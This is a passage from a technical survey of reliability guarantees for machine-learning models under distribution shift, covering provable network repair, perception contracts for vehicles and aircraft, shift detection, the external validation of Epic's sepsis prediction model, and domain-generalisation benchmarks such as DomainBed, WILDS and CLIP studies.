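Network weights belong to the designers, so changing them always changes the system's behaviour. Suppose the small network above must never output more than 1.5. Give its hidden units adjustable weights a and b, both currently 1, so that y = a h₁ + b h₂. On each side of the line x₁ = x₂, the output is a linear function of the inputs, so it is largest at a corner. The corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give three conditions:

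a + b ≤ 1.5, b ≤ 1.5, 2b ≤ 1.5.

The values closest to the original weights are a = b = 0.75. The repaired network provably obeys the limit on every input in the square. But the repair reduces every output by a quarter, including those that were already acceptable. Designers therefore have to measure the error rate again after a repair.

Changing an earlier layer is harder because it also changes which hidden units are on for a given input. Sotoudeh and Thakur solved this in 2021 with a method called provable repair, which keeps two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are on, and the edited copy calculates the values. The output then depends linearly on the weights of any single layer, so a linear program can find the smallest change that works or show that no change to that layer would.

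The method needs a condition for every corner of every linear piece of the region, and the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of dimensions. It therefore suits a list of individual inputs, or a region with only one or two dimensions, such as all the blends between a clear picture and a foggy one.

### Choosing networks that agree

Designers can also use a verifier to choose between networks. Amir and colleagues observe that networks trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, even if all of them did well in training. They suppose that good networks give similar answers on such inputs, while bad ones go wrong in different ways.

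Their method trains several networks that differ only in their random starting point. It joins each pair into one network with a shared input, and a verifier checks whether the pair's outputs ever differ by more than a given amount within the chosen region. Repeating the check with different amounts gives the pair's largest difference to any desired precision. The method then removes the quarter of the networks whose outputs differ most from the rest, recalculates, and repeats until the remaining networks differ from one another by about the same amount.

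They tested this on four tasks, with conditions well outside those in training:

- In Cartpole, a cart balances a pole. The platform reached 2.4 units to each side in training, and the new region extends to 10.
- In Mountain Car, a car has to build up enough momentum to leave a valley. The new target is further up the hill.
- Aurora learned with sending rates of up to 1.5 times the connection's capacity at the start, and the new conditions go up to 8 times.
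- In the arithmetic task, a network adds the first two of ten numbers. The numbers lay between −10 and 10 in training and between −1,000 and 1,000 in the test.

The last column below is the probability that the same number of networks, picked at random, would include no failures.

| Task | Networks | Failed in new conditions | Selected | Chance of avoiding all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16 | 11 | 3 | 1.8% |
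| Mountain Car | 16 | 4 | 5 | 18% |
| Aurora | 16 | 9 | 3 | 6.3% |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 5 | 3 | 8.3% |

None of the selected networks failed. Random selection would do this well in all four tasks only about once in 59,000 attempts, so the method is clearly better than chance. The arithmetic test was easier than it looks because the ten candidates were the five best and five worst of 50.

Methods of measuring disagreement that take less computation worked less well. When Amir and colleagues replaced the verifier with a gradient search for inputs on which two networks differ, the search often underestimated the largest difference, and the method kept some bad networks. Sampling 1,000 inputs had the same problem in two tasks. But the verifier required many queries, 48,000 for Cartpole alone, even though the Cartpole networks have only four inputs.

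The verifier proves only that the selected networks agree. To guarantee accuracy, designers would also have to assume that at least one of these networks is accurate to within some error e throughout the region. If no two of them differ by more than α there, all of them are then accurate to within e + α. But α can be large. In the arithmetic task, even the successful networks among those eliminated had an average largest disagreement of 180, for sums of at most 2,000. The networks would also agree on a mistake if they had all learned it from the training data. The method is therefore better for choosing a network than for setting the error limit in a contract.

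### Checking properties by running the program

If a network is too large for a verifier, designers can test a property instead of proving it. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis) builds on NOMOS, a tool that generates thousands of tests from preconditions and postconditions that users write for a model. The properties can compare several runs of the model. For example, if a model approves someone's loan, it should still approve it when that person's salary rises. The test doesn't check whether either answer is correct, so it needs no labels.

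Each test may call the model many times, which is expensive if each call is billed. For example, one property states that a simulated spacecraft should land at least as often in ten attempts from a higher start as in ten from a lower start. Testing this takes 20 calls. Suppose that after 15 calls the spacecraft has landed six times from the lower start and twice from the higher one, with three attempts left from the higher start. It can land at most five times from the higher start, so the property has already failed and the remaining calls are unnecessary. LAZ, a new version of the tool, detects such cases. It found the same number of violations as NOMOS and ran a median of 33% more tests per second.

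Passing random tests gives a weaker guarantee than a proof. If 10,000 tests find no violation, the violation rate is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence, but only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs.

Programmers can also put contracts on the code that builds and trains a model. Khairunnesa and colleagues found 413 such contracts in the Stack Overflow posts they studied. The most common ones restrict a single function argument or require calls in a certain order, such as fitting a model before using it to predict.

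*Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (Ahmed, Imtiaz et al., 2023) adds contracts to Keras, a widely used library for neural networks. The system, DL Contract, can check the state of the whole model and how its training progresses, as well as the arguments of each call. These checks are useful because mistakes in neural network programs often don't cause a crash. In one example, a program for recognising digits has the wrong final layer, the wrong loss function and unscaled input data. It runs normally but reaches only 9.78% accuracy in training, while a correct version reaches about 99%.

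One precondition stops training if the input values span a range greater than 2. A postcondition reports overfitting if the loss on validation data rises while the loss on training data does not. With 15 such contracts, DL Contract caught 259 of 272 buggy programs. It raised false alarms on 18 of 257 correct programs. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these false alarms to randomness in training. The checks made programs run about 15% slower, and developers can switch them off once the program is in use.

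These are useful results for programmers, but the contracts cover correct use of the software and not performance under distribution shift.

### Contracts between a network and the system around it

People usually want a guarantee about a whole system, for example that a car stays in its lane. Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the proof between the system's parts. Designers can prove separately that the vision network's output has a certain property, and that the controller keeps the car in its lane if the output has that property. They can later replace the network without repeating the proof for the controller, provided the new network meets the same contract.

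The claim about the network is the difficult one to verify, because nobody can mathematically define the set of all pictures that a camera might take when the car is 30 cm left of the centre line. This leaves a verifier with no correct answers to compare with the network's. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) therefore work backwards from the controller to a perception contract, which specifies the errors the network may make in each situation without making the system unsafe.

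The braking car from the previous section shows why the permitted error depends on the situation. At 20 m/s the car needs 50 m to stop. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the obstacle every 0.1 seconds, or every 2 m of travel, and the controller brakes fully once the estimate is 60 m or less. At a true distance of 100 m, one bad estimate does no harm. At 51 m, the car must brake immediately because it will be only 49 m away at the next estimate, so the network may overestimate the distance by at most 9 m.

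Astorga and colleagues applied this to a simulated electric car that uses a standard lane-detection network. The network estimates the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the road. As a safety condition, they required that a combined measure of these two quantities never increase from one step to the next. This condition was too strict near the centre, where a tiny error in the estimate could make the car steer slightly the wrong way. They therefore let the measure vary freely below a threshold that still kept the car well inside its lane.

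Their tool learns the contract from examples. It proposes a rule that accepts the network's safe estimates, and a solver searches for an estimate that meets the rule but would lead to an unsafe action. The tool adds any such case to the examples and repeats the process. The training data were 24,144 simulated pictures, divided into 40 regions by the car's position and angle. For speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, the tool found a contract for every region.

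In 30 of the regions, all the network's estimates on the training pictures were safe. In the other 10, some were unsafe, for instance when the car was near the edge of the lane and facing outwards, so the contract there excludes estimates that the network produces. No contract makes the car safe in those situations. On 800 new simulated drives, the contracts correctly separated safe estimates from unsafe ones 99.9% of the time in the 30 safe regions and 80% to 89% in the other 10.

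The second system was a farm robot that drives between rows of corn 76 cm apart. For this robot, the more detailed of two kinds of contract covered all 25 regions and correctly classified at least 99% of the estimates in 400 new simulated runs.

The contracts can also reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. In one picture, the network identified a three-lane road as having two lanes. The error was harmless at low speed, so a check on the car's position would have missed it. The contract had to hold at every speed in the range, so the estimate violated it. However, checking the contract requires the car's true position, which is available only in simulation or on a test track with extra sensors.

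### Landing an aircraft by camera

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to a harder problem. An aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 km away, using a camera to estimate its position, and must stay within a corridor that narrows towards the runway. The designers also want to know in which lighting conditions this is safe.

The algorithm starts with a wide range of conditions and works as follows:

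1. Sample positions and lighting conditions, run the vision system on each, and record its errors.
2. For each position, fit a range that contains a chosen share of the estimates.
3. Calculate everywhere the aircraft could go if its estimates were anywhere in those ranges.
4. If it could leave the corridor, remove the lighting conditions that cause large errors, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, and repeat.

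Li and colleagues wanted the contract to cover at least 90% of estimates. They used 40,000 samples to measure this share. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 34,500 are enough to measure it to within 1 percentage point at 99.9% confidence. After 12 rounds, the contract covered 92.4% of the samples.

They then ran the simulation in the lighting conditions that remained, and the aircraft stayed in the corridor in all 30 runs. In the conditions the algorithm had removed, the aircraft left the corridor in 8 of 10 runs. Some of the removed conditions were unexpected. With normal background light, glare from the sun at certain angles hid the runway markings, while in dim light the sun at the same angles helped.

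These results make the method useful for finding dangerous conditions, but they do not guarantee a safe landing. With no failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. The proof also assumes that every estimate stays within the contract, but in the 30 safe runs only 98.6% did, leaving about 14 per landing outside it. One run left the set of positions that the algorithm had calculated, although it stayed in the corridor.

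A second test used a racing drone whose vision system was much less reliable. The contract covered only 72.4% of the samples. The drone still completed all 20 simulated runs safely in the approved conditions and failed in 19 of 20 runs outside them.

Li and colleagues note that the contract makes sense only if the conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples used to build it. Under a different distribution, the share of estimates within the contract can fall, just as an ordinary error rate can rise. If an airport repainted its runway markings, the calculation of where the aircraft can go would still be correct for errors the contract allows, but the designers would need new pictures to check whether the vision system's errors stayed within those limits.

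## Whether the assumptions hold in use and whether a breach can be noticed

When an airport repaints its runway markings, its staff know about the change. More often, an assumption fails and nobody tells the designers. Researchers disagree about which assumptions a contract may contain. Some accept any assumption that is plausible for the task, while others accept only those that designers can check on the data they have. Amodei and colleagues leaned towards the stricter view when they objected that p* = p0 is hard to check. Testable learners put that view into practice by rejecting a test set whose inputs look wrong.

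A plausible assumption can support a much better guarantee, such as the exact error rate of 3.5% for the street camera under covariate shift. But if the assumption is false, the figure is wrong and the designers get no warning.

### Why covariate shift is untestable without labels

Suppose a model is trained to keep pictures with cars and discard the rest. Two customers use it while filming the same street, so their pictures have the same distribution. The first customer wants pictures with cars, as in training, but the second wants pictures of an empty road. If the model's error rate is 1% for the first customer, it is 99% for the second. The covariate shift assumption holds only for the first customer.

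A test for this breach can use the labelled training data and the customer's unlabelled pictures. Both have the same distribution in the two cases, so

P(alarm for the second customer) = P(alarm for the first customer).

If the designers allow false alarms 5% of the time, the test detects the breach only 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random. More pictures or a better algorithm would not help.

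A customer who has labels from p* can notice a breach quickly. For the customer who counts vans as cars, the model's error rate is about 9% instead of 1%. If this customer labels 100 random pictures and raises an alarm when the model gets four or more wrong, they will notice the breach about 98% of the time. If the error rate were still 1%, they would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time.

### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

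Designers can test an assumption that concerns only the inputs. Night pictures make up 10% of p0 but 60% of the street camera's pictures. If the designers check 20 pictures and raise an alarm when at least five are night pictures, they detect this shift more than 99.9% of the time. When the pictures still come from p0, they raise a false alarm about 4% of the time.

Some assumptions about labels also limit what the inputs can look like. In the earlier example, a medical test was positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. Under label shift, between 30% and 90% of all results must therefore be positive. If a clinic had 20% positive results, label shift could not hold there, but the 36% in the example is consistent with it.

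| Assumption | What unlabelled inputs from p* can show |
|---|---|
| p* = p0 | can refute it, but cannot confirm it |
| covariate shift | can neither refute nor confirm it |
| label shift | can sometimes refute it |
| no input is more than K times as likely as under p0 | can refute it for any group of inputs that designers can count |
| one rule in the class is right in training and in use | can neither refute nor confirm it |

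Under the strict standard, designers without labels from p* could therefore use almost none of the contracts for prediction. Even testable learners rely on the assumption in the last row. In practice, designers have to either trust some assumption about the labels or collect new labels. How much trust is reasonable depends on how often such assumptions fail.

### Which assumptions fail in tabular data

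The best evidence on this comes from tabular data, in which each example is a row of recorded facts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on US census and traffic data and tested them on other places and years. They used a method by Cai and colleagues to separate the effect of changed inputs from that of a changed relation between inputs and outputs. It compares the two relations on a shared distribution of inputs,

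s(x) ∝ p0(x) p*(x) / (p0(x) + p*(x)),

which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places. Let r₀(x) and r*(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the old and the new relation. The change in risk is then

R(p*) − R(p0) = (E_s[r₀] − E_p0[r₀]) + (E_s[r*] − E_s[r₀]) + (E_p*[r*] − E_s[r*]).

Only the relation changes in the middle term, and only the inputs change in the other two. Calculating the split requires labels from p*.

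The table gives their results for six natural shifts:

| Task | Training data | Test data | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Taxi trips | New York | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
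| Public health insurance | 2010 | 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of training and test data. In 87% of these pairs, the changed relation accounted for over half of the loss (the paper's introduction gives 80%). As a check, Liu and colleagues also created a covariate shift by changing the mix of ages within California, and the method correctly attributed none of that loss to a changed relation. The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to eight datasets and again found that changed relations were the most common kind of shift.

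Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause is missing inputs. People with the same job and education can earn different incomes in Puerto Rico and California because local economic conditions differ, and the table does not record those conditions. Liu and colleagues expect missing inputs to matter less for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what someone needs to give the right answer. If they are right, covariate shift is a reasonable assumption for recognising objects and a poor one for predicting income.

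These percentages depend partly on the method. Suppose the street-camera customer also uses a different labelling rule at night, which raises the night error rate from 5.5% to 7.5%. The overall error rate then rises from 1% to 4.7%. The changed relation accounts for 13% of this rise if we compare the two rules on the shared distribution, but 32% if we compare them on the camera's own pictures. Also, because all 169 pairs had large losses, we cannot use them to estimate how often a relation changes harmlessly, though the harmful changes are the ones that matter for a contract.

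Researchers may have overlooked the problem because of the data they used. In five popular tests of shifts between demographic groups, such as from white men to non-white women, a model trained on the first group did almost as well on the second as a model trained on the second. The results also weaken the case for estimating accuracy from patterns across many models. The models' accuracy in training and in use followed a line closely under the artificial covariate shift (R² = 0.84), but hardly at all for traffic accidents in Oregon (R² = 0.04).

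### The Epic sepsis model

Such a failure can go unnoticed in use, as a model for predicting sepsis illustrates. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic had developed it on data from three healthcare organisations, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

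Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, and random guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) measured an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

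In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores from after clinicians had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients. Epic and the hospital therefore meant different things by the output y, as in the example of the customer who counts vans as cars. Comparing the hospital's inputs with Epic's could not have revealed this difference.

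The timing of the scores made a large difference. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured it on 77,582 stays at the same hospital:

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% |

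The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said she suspected that some of the data reflected the clinicians' own suspicion. Early scores also rely on less data, which may explain part of the drop. An Epic spokesperson replied in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence of benefits to patients.

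The model also did poorly at hospitals other than Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model and found an average AUC of 0.65. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the range Epic had reported. Two other Epic models, for readmission and end-of-life care, also did worse than Epic had reported. But its model for detecting patients whose condition is deteriorating had an average AUC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic had reported.

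In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. All four had retrained the new version on their own patients, so the results support using local labels more than they show that the model works in an unfamiliar hospital. The threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, and 74% to 87% of the patients flagged at that threshold did not have sepsis. More than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025.

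Even the labels in that study may depend on the model. A patient counted as a sepsis case only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert can prompt them to order both. A false alert could then create a recorded case and make the model look more accurate. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version came into use, which suggests the effect was small.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, by testing the second version while clinicians could not see its scores. Without local retraining, its AUC was 0.86 when they used the maximum score from each stay, but 0.62 when they asked throughout each stay whether sepsis would follow within eight hours. The repeated predictions gave 24 false alerts for each true one. A contract for such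 a model therefore has to specify how to count its predictions.

### Detecting a change in the inputs

Changes in the inputs are easier to detect. A two-sample test compares inputs from p0 with inputs from use and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. Pictures have too many pixels to compare directly, so designers first reduce each one to a few numbers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares ways of doing this under a range of shifts. The best approach was to run the inputs through an already trained classifier and test whether its outputs had changed.

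One common test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of an output in the two samples. Suppose the classifier has 10 outputs, the sample from p0 is very large, and there are n new inputs. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, designers can test each output at the 0.5% level. An alarm then requires a gap of about 1.73/√n, which is 17 percentage points for 100 new inputs and 1.7 points for 10,000. The test can therefore miss a serious shift when there are few new inputs and raise an alarm over a trivial one when there are many.

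Detecting that a single input is unfamiliar is much harder than detecting a shift in a batch. No picture is more than six times as likely from the street camera as under p0, so a detector that flags 5% of ordinary pictures can flag at most 6 × 5% = 30% of the camera's pictures, even if its designers know both distributions exactly. A single night picture is not unusual enough for a detector to flag it reliably, although 20 pictures together are enough to detect the shift.

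Designers also usually have to build such a detector without examples of what it should detect. Any detector that accepts some inputs will miss an unfamiliar distribution made up entirely of those inputs, and more data from p0 cannot rule out that distribution. If unfamiliar inputs never resembled familiar ones, designers could flag everything outside the region that p0 covers, but they would have to learn the edge of that region from a limited sample, which requires assuming something about its shape. A detector can't replace assumptions about p* because it also relies on assumptions.

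### Detecting a harmful change

A change in the inputs may do no harm. In *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, Ginsberg (2023) blacked out the corners of pictures of handwritten digits. A test on the pixels could easily detect the change, but a simple network still classified nearly all the digits correctly. He also trained a model on heart patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The distribution of each input looked similar in the two groups, but the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.42.

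Ginsberg's method, Detectron, looks for shifts that matter to a particular model. It builds on the same theory as Rejectron and works as follows:

1. Train several new classifiers to agree with the original model on the training data but to disagree with it on a batch of new inputs.
2. Do the same for many batches from p0, and choose a threshold that the number of disagreements exceeds only 5% of the time.
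3. Raise an alarm if the number of disagreements on the new batch exceeds that threshold.

If the training data largely determine the answers on the new inputs, the classifiers cannot disagree much without also getting training examples wrong. With batches of only 50 pictures, Detectron detected the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the newer set of test pictures, 83% of the time. If designers tested a new batch every day and the results were independent, they would have a 97% chance of detecting this shift within two days, but they would also get about 18 false alarms a year.

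Detectron's result depends on the kind of classifier and how long it trains. Very simple classifiers may be unable to disagree even on unfamiliar inputs. Very flexible ones can eventually disagree on every new input, including those from p0, so designers have to stop the training early. Detectron also assumes covariate shift and, like any test without labels from p*, can't detect a change in the labels alone.

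Disagreement shows that the training data don't determine the answers, but the original model may still be right, so a person has to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones helps with this, because it can pick out the examples most typical of the shift. If these are pictures with black corners, for example, the designers can probably ignore the alarm.

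### Labelled samples from use

Checking labels on a random sample from use would detect harmful shifts of every kind, including changes in the labels. The sample must include cases the system did not flag. A hospital that checked only patients with alerts would never find the 67% of sepsis cases that the first Epic model missed. The labels must also follow the definition the user cares about, and the system should influence them as little as possible.

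This requires a large sample when the outcome is rare. Sepsis occurred in about 3.3% of stays in both 2026 studies of the second version, so a random sample of 1,000 stays would include only about 33 cases. If the model catches 60% of cases, that sample would estimate that rate only to within about 17 percentage points at 95% confidence. Estimating it to within 5 points takes about 370 cases, or about 11,000 stays. A large hospital system can collect that many in a few months, but a small hospital may need to combine its data with other hospitals' data.

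Designers can get by with fewer labels if they choose which examples to label. Liu and colleagues used a few thousand labelled examples from a new place to find the groups for which the relation had changed most. Between California and Puerto Rico, these included college graduates in business and education. Designers could then label more examples from those groups first, along with a smaller random sample in case the change is elsewhere.

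Few users routinely collect or publish such data. According to the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, US health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them locally. The study cites a Microsoft Teams meeting as its source for Epic's own figures on the second version of its sepsis tool. If developers and users regularly published labelled results from use, researchers could count how often each assumption held for images, text and patient records. Designers could then judge a plausible assumption by its record in similar uses, even when they had no labels of their own.

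## Whether the methods beat ordinary training, and what they cost

Ordinary training pools all the training data and minimises the average loss. If it does just as well as a method with a contract, the method is of little use even when its assumption holds. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Those who build methods such as invariant risk minimisation around an explicit assumption expect networks to rely on any pattern that works in training unless the designers prevent it. Others expect larger and more varied training data to make models robust without any stated guarantee.

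### DomainBed

Before 2020, many papers reported gains over ordinary training, but they used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods under equal conditions. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven collections of pictures, each divided into domains. One collection, PACS, is divided into art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

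The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training | Specialised methods |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 to 67.2 |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8 | 61.1 to 64.7 |
| Labelled data from the hidden domain | 68.9 | 68.2 to 69.4 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the collections, by 0.8 to 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training pictures, such as cropping and recolouring. They don't rule out that specialised methods could do better. Each method makes a different assumption about what stays the same across domains, so its success depends on the problem.

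Results on one collection, Colored MNIST, show why the choice of settings matters. The colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label, but the relationship reverses in one of the three domains. When settings were chosen using labelled data from the hidden domain, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. When they were chosen using held-out data from the training domains, both reached about 52%. If the hidden domain is the reversed one, colour predicts the label well in the training domains, so checking models on those domains favours the ones that use colour. The method could produce a better model, but its designers couldn't identify it without labels from p*. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. That rule adds an assumption to the contract. Leaving out one domain at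 a time, for instance, assumes that the domains are a random sample.

### WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label some cartoons. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts that people meet in real applications. Four of them are:

- iWildCam, in which a model identifies animals in pictures from new wildlife cameras.
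- Camelyon17, in which it detects tumours in tissue from a new hospital.
- FMoW, in which it classifies land use in later satellite pictures. The score is for the worst region.
- CivilComments, in which it detects toxic comments. The score is for the worst demographic group.

The figures below are accuracies in per cent, except those for iWildCam, which are F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall). CORAL trains a network to produce features with similar means and covariances in every domain.

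| Dataset | Familiar data, ordinary training | Shifted data, ordinary training | CORAL | Invariant risk minimisation | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

A model may score lower on shifted data just because those data are harder. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to detect where wheat grows densely. Koh and colleagues therefore tried to measure both scores on the same shifted test data, adding some shifted examples to the training data to get the "familiar" score. They did this for FMoW, so its loss of 16 points is due to the shift. For CivilComments, the familiar score is the average over all comments.

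Ordinary training had the highest score on eight of the ten datasets. Group DRO won clearly on CivilComments, the only dataset in which every test group also appears in training, which is the situation its contract assumes. On iWildCam, where the test cameras are new, it did much worse than ordinary training.

Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only datasets where the shift caused a large drop in performance. They left out others, such as object recognition for self-driving cars in new places, because the shift did little harm. WILDS therefore can't show how often shifts are harmful.

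### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

If ordinary training is hard to beat, designers might do best to improve accuracy on familiar data. The main evidence for this comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to deep networks, and plotted accuracy on p* against accuracy on p0 after the probit transform. The points fit a straight line with R² = 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.984 for FMoW. Larger networks, longer training and more data from p0 moved models along the line but not off it.

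The relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data fails for some shifts. Among models with 95% accuracy on the Camelyon17 hospitals they were trained on, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, R² fell to 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures.

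They also give a simple model that explains the line. Two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally common, and the inputs are normally distributed around yμ with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. The shift moves the centres to y(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a direction of length 1, and changes the standard deviation to γσ. For a linear classifier with weights θ of length 1,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on p0) = θ·μ/σ,

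Φ⁻¹(accuracy on p*) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(accuracy on p0) + β θ·Δ/(γσ).

The first term on the right gives the straight line. If Δ is random and d is large, Δ is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero.

Suppose d = 100,000, α/γ = 0.7 and β/(γσ) = 2. A classifier with 95% accuracy on p0 then has 87.5% accuracy on p*, and a random Δ changes this by less than half a point with 95% probability. But if an adversary who knows the classifier chooses a Δ of the same size that points directly against θ, accuracy falls to 20%. A contract that covers every shift of this size can therefore guarantee only 20%, even though a benchmark of randomly chosen shifts would almost always show about 87.5%.

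### What broad pretraining changed

Pretraining on other data can also move a model off the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line on iWildCam but stayed on the usual one for FMoW. The best-known example of broad pretraining is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It was trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web, and can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a description of each label. CLIP did far better than earlier networks on sketches, paintings and other unusual pictures.

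CLIP differed from earlier networks in its loss function, training data and use of captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributed its robustness mainly to the training distribution, after experiments that ruled out the number of examples, the captions and the loss function. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treated the cause as an open question. Varied training data might have helped CLIP learn features that work for unfamiliar kinds of picture, or it might already have included the kinds in the tests.

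An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test pictures from web data and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were still sketches, paintings or similar works, which they call renditions. They trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million pictures that were almost all photographs, and compared it with CLIP trained on a random web sample of the same size. The tests contained only photographs or only renditions:

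| Training data | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The relative gap on renditions was about as large with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, which is strong evidence that most of the gain came from wider coverage. Photographs also helped a little, since models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

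Wider coverage still helps someone writing a contract, because a condition that was missing from the training data can become one that is only rare. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the web data. For a customer whose pictures are all renditions of the same kinds, K in the earlier K-fold bound is therefore at most about 13, whereas it would be infinite if the training data had no renditions. But a limit of 13 times the error rate is useful only if that rate is below about 8%, and these models' error rates were far higher.

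### Results since CLIP

Starting from a pretrained network changed the DomainBed comparison. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, repeated it on five of the datasets with an open version of CLIP. They also split the test pictures by how closely the network matched each one to its correct label before any further training. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

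| Further training | All pictures | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary training | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the hidden domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Ordinary training made the pretrained network worse. CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state, beat ordinary training by 12.6 points. Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings, so the tuning was less even than in the original study, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. CLIPood also did better on the poorly matched pictures, though its accuracy there was much lower. These tests may make pretrained models look better than they are, since *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the pretraining data may already contain similar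 pictures.

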